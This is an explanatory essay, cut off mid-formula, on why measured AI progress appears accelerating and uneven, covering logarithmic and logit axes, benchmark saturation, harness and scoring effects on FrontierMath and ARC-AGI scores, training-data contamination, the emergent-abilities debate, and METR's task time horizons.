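# Why measured AI progress looks accelerating and uneven

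## How to read a chart of AI capability over time

AI capability is what an AI system can do, such as how many questions it answers correctly, whether the programs it writes run, and how much work it finishes without help. Researchers measure it by giving successive systems the same tasks, then plot each result against the system's release date. Most recent charts cover large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Readers of these charts tend to see progress as accelerating, with each year bringing more than the last. They also tend to see it as uneven, because a model can do work that defeats most adults and then fail at something a child can do.

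In 2021, a model at OpenAI scored 55% on a set of grade-school math problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023, OpenAI's best model found the same test easy. The newest evidence that progress is speeding up comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

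How much of a figure like that reflects the models, and how much reflects the way they were measured, depends on what the dots on the chart represent, which scale the vertical axis uses, and what the author means by "faster".

### What the dots stand for

Most charts start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a typical benchmark, is a broad exam on subjects from history and genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces how models have scored on it. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 managed 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when MMLU appeared in 2020, reached 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. That left little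 room for improvement, and companies stopped reporting MMLU scores.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and it can no longer separate them. Researchers respond with a harder test. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4% on it, while frontier models were scoring about 90% on MMLU. The score was lower because the test was harder, and the two numbers have no common unit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that when tests replace one another this quickly, there is nothing on which to draw a long-term trend line.

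The other choice is which models to plot. A frontier model is one of the most capable at its release. Many charts narrow the selection further to a record series, which includes only models that beat every earlier model when they came out. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a record series for its capability index. The series omits Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026 and scored 161.6, because Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. Epoch AI gives each score a 90% confidence interval of roughly six points, so which model ranks higher is close to a coin toss, but the line includes only Fable 5.

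A chart that plots only record-setting models cannot fall, because it leaves out disappointing releases. Models that scored too high by luck are more likely to be included than models that scored too low. Frequent releases can also look like fast progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI checked for such effects by running the same analysis on four versions of its data: record-setters only, the main numbered releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, and the daily version with straight lines drawn between records. The broad conclusions held in all four, which is fair reassurance about Epoch AI's data but not about charts that have not been checked this way.

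### Which axis

Take an invented quantity that doubles every year.

| Year | Value | Gain on the year before | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 curves upward as the gains grow. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. Each doubling is then the same height, and the same series forms a straight line.

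Superlinear means growing faster than a straight line on the axis in use, so the term is clear only when the axis is specified. The series above is superlinear on an ordinary axis and exactly linear on a logarithmic one. Growth by a constant factor, as in that series, is exponential. Superexponential growth is faster still and bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. The series 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024 is superexponential because its yearly factor rises from 2 to 16.

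The best-known chart in the field, METR's plot of the length of task that models can complete, uses a logarithmic axis, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the New York Times, in a feature that The Indian Express reprinted, that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". On an ordinary axis, the same data form a steepening curve, with GPT-4's 4 minutes barely above zero beside the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6. Both charts are correct, but people who compare conclusions without comparing axes can misunderstand each other. Epoch AI, for instance, takes the logarithm of METR's figures before fitting anything, so the curve that it labels "exponential" is a double exponential in hours and minutes.

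People usually describe exponential growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its fitted growth rate. If a quantity rises from *a* to *b* over a period *T*, the doubling time is *T* × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*). Lee gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 45-fold rise, or about 5.5 doublings, in 29 months, which is one doubling every 5.3 months. The same calculation from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives two doublings in six months, or one every three months.

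Two points are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate, and the Opus 4.6 figure has an especially wide margin of error, so researchers fit a line through many models and calculate the doubling time from its slope. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. Doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by about 3.3 in a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, while doubling every three months multiplies it by 16. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant and superexponential if it keeps shrinking.

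### Percentages and the logistic curve

Test scores need separate treatment because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. On a percentage axis, a gain from 50% to 60% has the same height as a gain from 89% to 99%, but the first removes a fifth of a model's errors and the second removes ten elevenths.

Statisticians avoid this problem by using the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the probability of success. The logit is 0 when *p* is 50%, because the odds are even, and it has no upper or lower limit. The inverse formula, *p* = 1/(1+e^(−*x*)), turns a logit *x* back into a probability, and its graph is the S-shaped logistic curve.

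| Logit | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

If a line of models improves by exactly 2 logits every year, moving through the table from left to right, its yearly gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. Measured in percentages, progress appears to speed up sharply in the second year and slow down sharply in the fourth, even though the gain in logits is the same every year. So an upward bend in the lower half of a benchmark's range is weak evidence of acceleration, and a flattening near the top is equally weak evidence of a slowdown.

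The logit fixes only part of the problem, because it assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, and real tests often have a narrower range. The step from GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU to GPT-4.1's 90.2% is 0.37 logits. Before taking the logit of scores on WeirdML, a coding benchmark, Epoch AI rescales them so that the guessing rate counts as zero and the best attainable score as one. Doing the same to MMLU, with a guessing rate of 25% and a best attainable score of 93%, more than doubles the step between the two models, to about 0.9 logits.

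### Three events that all go by the name of acceleration

In this invented example, the axis is settled and a score has been rising by 10 points a year. Three things could happen after year 2. A one-off jump adds 15 extra points once and leaves the yearly rate at 10. A steeper slope permanently doubles the rate to 20 points a year. A rising slope keeps increasing the rate, by 5 points a year every year.

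| Year | No change | One-off jump | Steeper slope | Rising slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 115 | 180 | 280 |

The jump and the rising slope give the same score in year 4, and the steeper slope and the rising slope give the same score in year 5. A few noisy dots after the change could fit any of the three, but extending the lines to year 10 gives forecasts that differ by a factor of more than two.

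Real data can mix these patterns. Epoch AI compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with earlier models. It found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times steeper, though it notes that several other superlinear curves fit nearly as well. The date of the change also depends on the method. When Epoch AI splits its index by type of model, it gets 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, which began to appear in September 2024. When it looks for a single bend in the record series, it gets about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

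Rising slopes are harder to find, and some of them come from combining series that grow at different rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at the revenue of leading AI companies, which seems to follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But its yearly growth factors are 3.2, 4.7 and, annualised for the part of 2026 that he had, 8. He attributes the rise to Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The total can therefore grow faster each year even if neither company does. For example, if a firm that grows 3.5-fold a year starts with 90% of the revenue and a firm that grows tenfold starts with 10%, the total multiplies by 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third.

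People already disagree about which of these events METR's finding about Anthropic describes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone allow a modest reading, in which capability stepped up once at Anthropic's Mythos model and the rate otherwise stayed the same. He thinks this reading no longer holds once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the chart. The choice of models does affect the estimate. An earlier Anthropic document gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to the unreleased models it included.

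Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025, the comparison period, may have been unusually slow. The 1.9-times acceleration is a ratio of recent growth to growth in that period, so a slow baseline would raise it just as faster recent growth would.

### What the different kinds of evidence measure

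A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combine many benchmarks into one number per model using item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Researchers also fit a straight line, a line with a kink and a steepening curve to the same data and compare how well each predicts results not used in the fit. Comparisons across tasks measure how far a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people. Studies of real work measure how using AI changes the time people spend on their own jobs or the output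 they finish.

### Jaggedness

This unevenness is called jaggedness. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains that the term refers to a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do, usually judged by what people find easy or hard. The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, contrasts two results (Stanford HAI, 2026). Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. On ClockBench, a test of reading the time from analog clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to the summary by the United Nations University.

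The clock score is from spring 2026 at the latest, and models have improved since. Ethan Mollick tried a new Claude model before its November 2026 launch. He writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

AI capability is also uneven across tasks, so a chart may not show how fast AI is improving at tasks it doesn't cover. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. These fields are convenient for both training and testing because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose quality is harder to verify.

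## Scores on single benchmarks

A steady gain in logits can produce a sharp jump in percentage scores, and how sharp depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The yearly gains of 10, 38, 38 and 10 points in the earlier example apply to a test whose questions are all equally hard, and few real tests are like that.

### One rate of progress, two tests

In the simplest form of item response theory, each model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *d*, both in logits, and the chance of a right answer is 1/(1+e^(−(*θ*−*d*))). A model has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability and an 88% chance on one that is 2 logits easier. In a hypothetical example, ability rises by 2 logits a year, from −4 to +4, and each year's model takes two tests. Every question on Test A has difficulty 0, while the difficulties on Test B are spread evenly from −4 to +4. The expected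 score on Test B is the average of the logistic curve over that range, or (1/8) × ln[(1+e^(*θ*+4))/(1+e^(*θ*−4))].

| Year | Ability | Test A | Gain | Test B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | – | 8.7% | – |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 | 26.6% | 17.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 | 50.0% | 23.4 |
| 4 | +2 | 88.1% | 38.1 | 73.4% | 23.4 |
| 5 | +4 | 98.2% | 10.1 | 91.3% | 17.9 |

Someone who saw only Test A would report a breakthrough in year 3, while scores on Test B rise in nearly a straight line. Models become able to answer all of Test A's questions at about the same time, while they can answer a few more of Test B's questions each year. The same models take 2.2 years to climb from 10% to 90% on Test A and 3.8 years on Test B.

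Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game with adjustable difficulty. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the base setting, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting Astra won 17%, and most of the other models won almost nothing. Astra's scores at the two settings differ by about 5.5 logits, though the model and the game are the same. A chart of the base setting would show scores rising steeply and then levelling off near 100%, while a chart of the hardest setting would show them just starting to rise above zero.

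### Why new benchmarks start near zero

A benchmark that current models already pass is of little use, so designers choose tasks that those models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, was built to be hard for AI and to favor human experts, according to VentureBeat (2026). Scores on every new benchmark therefore start at the flat left end of the logistic curve, before the steep part. As a result, scores on recent benchmarks will appear to accelerate even if ability is rising steadily.

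Some of the early rise can be due to chance. Suppose a designer writes questions like those on Test B and removes every question that today's best model, with an ability of 0, gets right on one attempt. That model scores 0% on the remaining questions, but some of its failures were bad luck. If it took the filtered test again, unchanged, it should score about 24%. Next year's model, at +2, should score 54%, and the one after that 84%. The published scores would be 0%, 54% and 84%, instead of 50%, 73% and 91% on the unfiltered test. Nearly half of the first year's gain, 24 of 54 points, comes from the filter.

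How much this matters for a real benchmark depends on how the designers chose their questions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, set the difficulty of its newest one by testing people, so the luck effect should be small there. But designers can still choose a type of task that models are weak at. ARC Prize's second benchmark is effectively saturated, and the foundation is preparing a fourth for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

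Stanford HAI's AI Index says, according to VentureBeat, that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". This could be a sign of real acceleration, but only if the new tests were as far beyond the models' abilities at launch as the old tests were. Launch scores can't establish that. A model could score 0.3% on a test that is 6 logits too hard for it, or on one where it gets a few points by luck and every other question is 10 logits too hard.

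### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened with 50 problems, 48 of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason, run Python code and submit one answer, which is marked right or wrong.

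| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | Old set, small token budget, 8 of 48 runs hit network errors |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Old set |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Old set, 3 of 48 runs lost |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Old set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected set |

The table goes from one problem solved to nearly all of them in fourteen months. Several things changed along the way besides the model.

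In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold, to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), because models were increasingly running out. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models. Grok 4's result dates from July, under the old budget, and network errors hit eight of its 48 runs. Epoch AI generally marked such runs as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro lost three runs and would have scored 25% instead of 19% if it had solved all three. In January 2026 Epoch AI also found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points on a test this short, and adjusted the scores of several OpenAI models.

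The number of attempts also affects the score. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs. Across both runs it solved eight different problems, or 17%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The harness, meaning the software around a model during a test, can have a larger effect. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* gives 48% for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents on a problem, and 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself. Plotting that system as if it were a new model would show a jump of 29 percentage points.

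The biggest change was to the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in Tier 4, and corrected 123 and removed 5 in the easier tiers. These changes affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

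Part of the rise from 38% to 98% on Tier 4 may come from the repair of 19 faulty problems. Suppose, as an extreme case, that none of them could earn a point before June. The best possible score on the old set would then have been 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 61% on a clean set. On that assumption, the repair accounts for 23 of the 60 points, and a large rise remains. The exact size of that rise is harder to state, because 98% on a set this small means one problem missed, and a second miss would have lowered the logit by 0.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 98% and calls the benchmark saturated, which is fair, since a later model could improve on that score by only one problem.

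OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. If that access had helped its models, they should do better on those 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the ones it couldn't, a difference Epoch AI did not consider statistically significant. This is only one check on one model, but it gives no evidence that the access raised scores.

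### ARC-AGI-2

In the ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, the solver sees a few examples of a visual transformation and has to work out the rule behind them. For ARC-AGI-2, the directory site There's An AI For That lists company-reported scores with their dates, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports one score that the foundation verified.

| Date | Model | Score | Logit |
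|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.81 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 1.21 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | 1.61 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 1.73 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 2.24 |

The record rose by about 10.5 points a month from December to early March, then by about 1.5 points a month until late July. This is a sevenfold slowdown in points but a little under fourfold in logits, so the approach to 100% explains only part of the flattening. Faulty or ambiguous puzzles may explain some of the rest, because they would put the true ceiling below 100%, as on MMLU. There may also have been a real slowdown on this kind of puzzle.

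A separate contest on the same benchmark offers cash prizes for small systems that run offline. According to Faisal, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Progress on the benchmark therefore appears to speed up sharply in the contest but slow down among commercial models.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third ARC-AGI benchmark, launched in March 2026, puts models in small turn-based games without telling them the rules or goal. People with no preparation solved all the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that no model reached 1% at launch. The records since then, all on ARC Prize's basic setup, are listed below.

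| Date | Model | Score | Gain in points | Multiple of the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 2.1 |
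| By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 18.5 | 1.3 |

The gain in points from one record to the next grew until September, but the ratio of each record to the previous one peaked with GPT-5.6 Sol and has fallen since.

The scoring rule also affects the shape of the curve. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, squares the result and caps it at 1. In The Decoder's example, a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1% rather than 10%. If a model finished every level with five times as many actions as a person, and each successor halved that count, their scores would be 4%, 16%, 64% and 100%. The share of games completed would be 100% throughout.

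The score also depends on which human player the model is compared with. At launch, The Decoder described the reference as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared Astra with the median player among those who completed a level, and found that Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels. The median player is easier to match, so the same performance can score higher. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 14, a model that takes 14 scores 100% against the median player and 51% against the second-best.

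ARC Prize also rewrote its standard prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, inviting the model to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The early rise in scores from 0.43% to 1.5% therefore includes a change of instructions. That rise is small in percentage points, but it is a large part of the early growth when scores are plotted as ratios.

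### The same model on the same day

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses and different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. The first was at the maximum setting and the second at high. At the maximum setting on both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

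The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

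| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the effort setting moves the score by 45 points, and the model does worse with a little thinking than with none. With the adapter, the setting hardly changes the score. On the games that both setups solved, the adapter runs used about half the tokens and were 3.7 times as fast. A model that has to work out the same game again at every move wastes much of its reasoning, and the Standard score partly measures how well it handles this repetition.

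ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score belongs on the chart. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it tests every model under the same conditions, and argues that a truly general AI should manage under them. OpenAI complained that those conditions put its models at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that changing two settings in the public interface raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from its official 7.8% to 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5. Chollet replied that testers may not use custom software built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

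The ban on custom software has a good reason, which is that builders can tailor their software to games they already know. The Decoder reports that in an early test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handcrafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. In July 2026, five days after the official record reached 30.2%, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with a self-reported 100% on the public demonstration games, which anyone can study beforehand.

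By December, which model led on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. From September to December, the Astra line gained 7.6 points on the Standard harness and made no measurable progress with the adapter. In the summer, the newsletter writer Alberto had extended the chart's trend line in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and concluded that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. They did so with the adapter in September, but had not done so on the Standard harness by December.

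A chart that switches harnesses partway through can exaggerate progress. Comparing Opus 5's Standard score of 30.2% with Astra's adapter score of 99.9% makes AI seem to have solved the benchmark in six weeks, with a gain of 69.7 points. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 32.5 points, less than half as much.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model's score can also rise because the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data. The clearest dispute over this concerns Claude Opus 5, which nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones.

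The Decoder compares the result with Opus 5's performance on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where the model tied with two others and improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on that genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. I would not call such training cheating. A student who practices past papers does learn something, but the exam result overstates how well the student will do on a new kind of question. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) made a similar point about 2025's models, reporting that their reasoning performance still depended on what the training data covered and that this was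 creating new forms of contamination.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, rose from 60% to near 100% in a year, according to AI Index figures reported by VentureBeat. Flawed tests lower these scores by rejecting correct repairs, while exposure to the benchmark in training raises them. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro for both problems.

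Faulty tests can reveal memorization. If 15% of a benchmark's tests reject correct answers, a model that hasn't memorized solutions can't do much better than 85%. A model that scores 95% has passed at least two thirds of the faulty tests, and the easiest way to do that is to reproduce the particular solution the test's author had in mind. The gain from 85% to 95% would therefore be evidence of memorization.

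### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give a point only when everything is right. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and success at each step is independent, its chance of finishing is the chance of getting each step right raised to the fiftieth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all 50 right | 0.5% | 7.7% | 36% | 61% | 78% |

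With partial credit, the score rises from 90 to 99.5, which looks unremarkable, but under all-or-nothing scoring the same models go from hopeless to useful. Both scores are valid, but someone who needs the whole task done cares about the all-or-nothing score.

Requiring repeated success has the same effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% on a single attempt, and a model that scored 80% on a single attempt would get 33% on all five.

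Partial-credit scores have problems too, mostly in how they are tallied. OpenAI reported that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks are 7.4% of the test, so excluding them could have shifted Fable's score by several points in either direction.

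### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated this question in relation to model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that appear only once models grow past some threshold. On tasks that test such an ability, models perform at chance below the threshold and well above chance beyond it. If they were right, nobody could predict from today's models what a larger one would be able to do.

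Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argue that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics produce smooth and predictable change. The 50-step table above shows how this happens. An exact-match score requires every token of the answer to be right, so it stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though per-token accuracy improves gradually throughout.

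Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, they used measures that give credit for partly correct text to score three tasks that require a written answer, and the jump appeared under every measure. They concluded that exact matching couldn't fully explain it. But they tested only three tasks this way, and left out two others on which partial credit makes no sense.

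*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) gave a stronger reply. It plotted performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during training, instead of against model size. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, it measured right-or-wrong accuracy and two continuous scores. The first was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The second was the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, which is 0.75 for a model that gives four options equal probability. All three measures improved markedly once the loss fell below a certain level. The paper proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition doesn't require a sudden jump, so meeting it doesn't show that an ability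 appeared abruptly.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied models trained repeatedly from different random starting points. On a task such as adding long numbers, the models' scores fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token. So at least some jumps in small models on narrow tasks don't come from the scoring rule.

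The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of 1,186 models on six broad benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. The re-analysis found "gradual emergent abilities", and none of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. A broad exam may behave like Test B, where many small skills arrive at different times and the total score rises smoothly, but the survey doesn't test this explanation.

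The dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly hasn't ended, but both sides have conceded some points because of the evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the claim that they do, followed by the objection that this depends on the metric. Few would now deny that a scoring rule can make progress look like a jump, but which measure matters is still an open question. For example, a model that gets 98% of the digits right in a long sum is better than one that gets 90%, but its answer is still wrong.

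### What a raw score series can show about acceleration

A score series gives a reliable ranking if the questions, harness and scoring rule stay the same and the gaps are larger than the noise. It can also show when models first became able to do a task. ARC-AGI-3 is a good example, because no model could play its games in March 2026 and several could by December, whatever the true shape of the curve.

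A percentage score ranks models but doesn't establish how far apart they are, so it can't show whether the steps between them are growing. Stretching parts of the axis can turn any rising series of scores into a straight line without changing the models' ranking.

Logits help only if the test behaves the way the formula assumes. Between GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July, the ARC-AGI-2 record rose by half a logit, while the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 4.6 logits. The ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a share of questions answered correctly, so the conversion is shaky there, and Opus 5 may have trained on similar games. Even so, two benchmarks from one organization give growth rates that differ by a factor of nine, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is closer to the general pace of AI.

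A bend in a single series is worth taking seriously when it remains after scores are converted to logits, falls in the middle of the scale, and appears at the same date on other tests with different question types and an unchanged harness. None of the three series above meets all these conditions. FrontierMath's questions changed just before its largest jump, progress on ARC-AGI-2 was already slowing, and ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed near zero for the first months.

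The alternative is to replace percentages with a unit that means the same thing at every level of difficulty. METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person, though few of its tasks are still hard for current models.

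## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can finish

Human working time isn't tied to any one test, so testers who use it as their unit can add harder tasks later and keep earlier results on the same chart. METR has based its time horizons on this idea since March 2025.

### How METR gets from 228 tasks to one number

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, most of which involve software. They take humans from about one second to more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe typical tasks as "implement this function" or "train this classifier".

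METR times software engineers on the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 2 hours and 8 hours give a task length of 4 hours, where an ordinary average would give 5. For the 29% of tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts each task without help, typically eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. The time the model takes doesn't count. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

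logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

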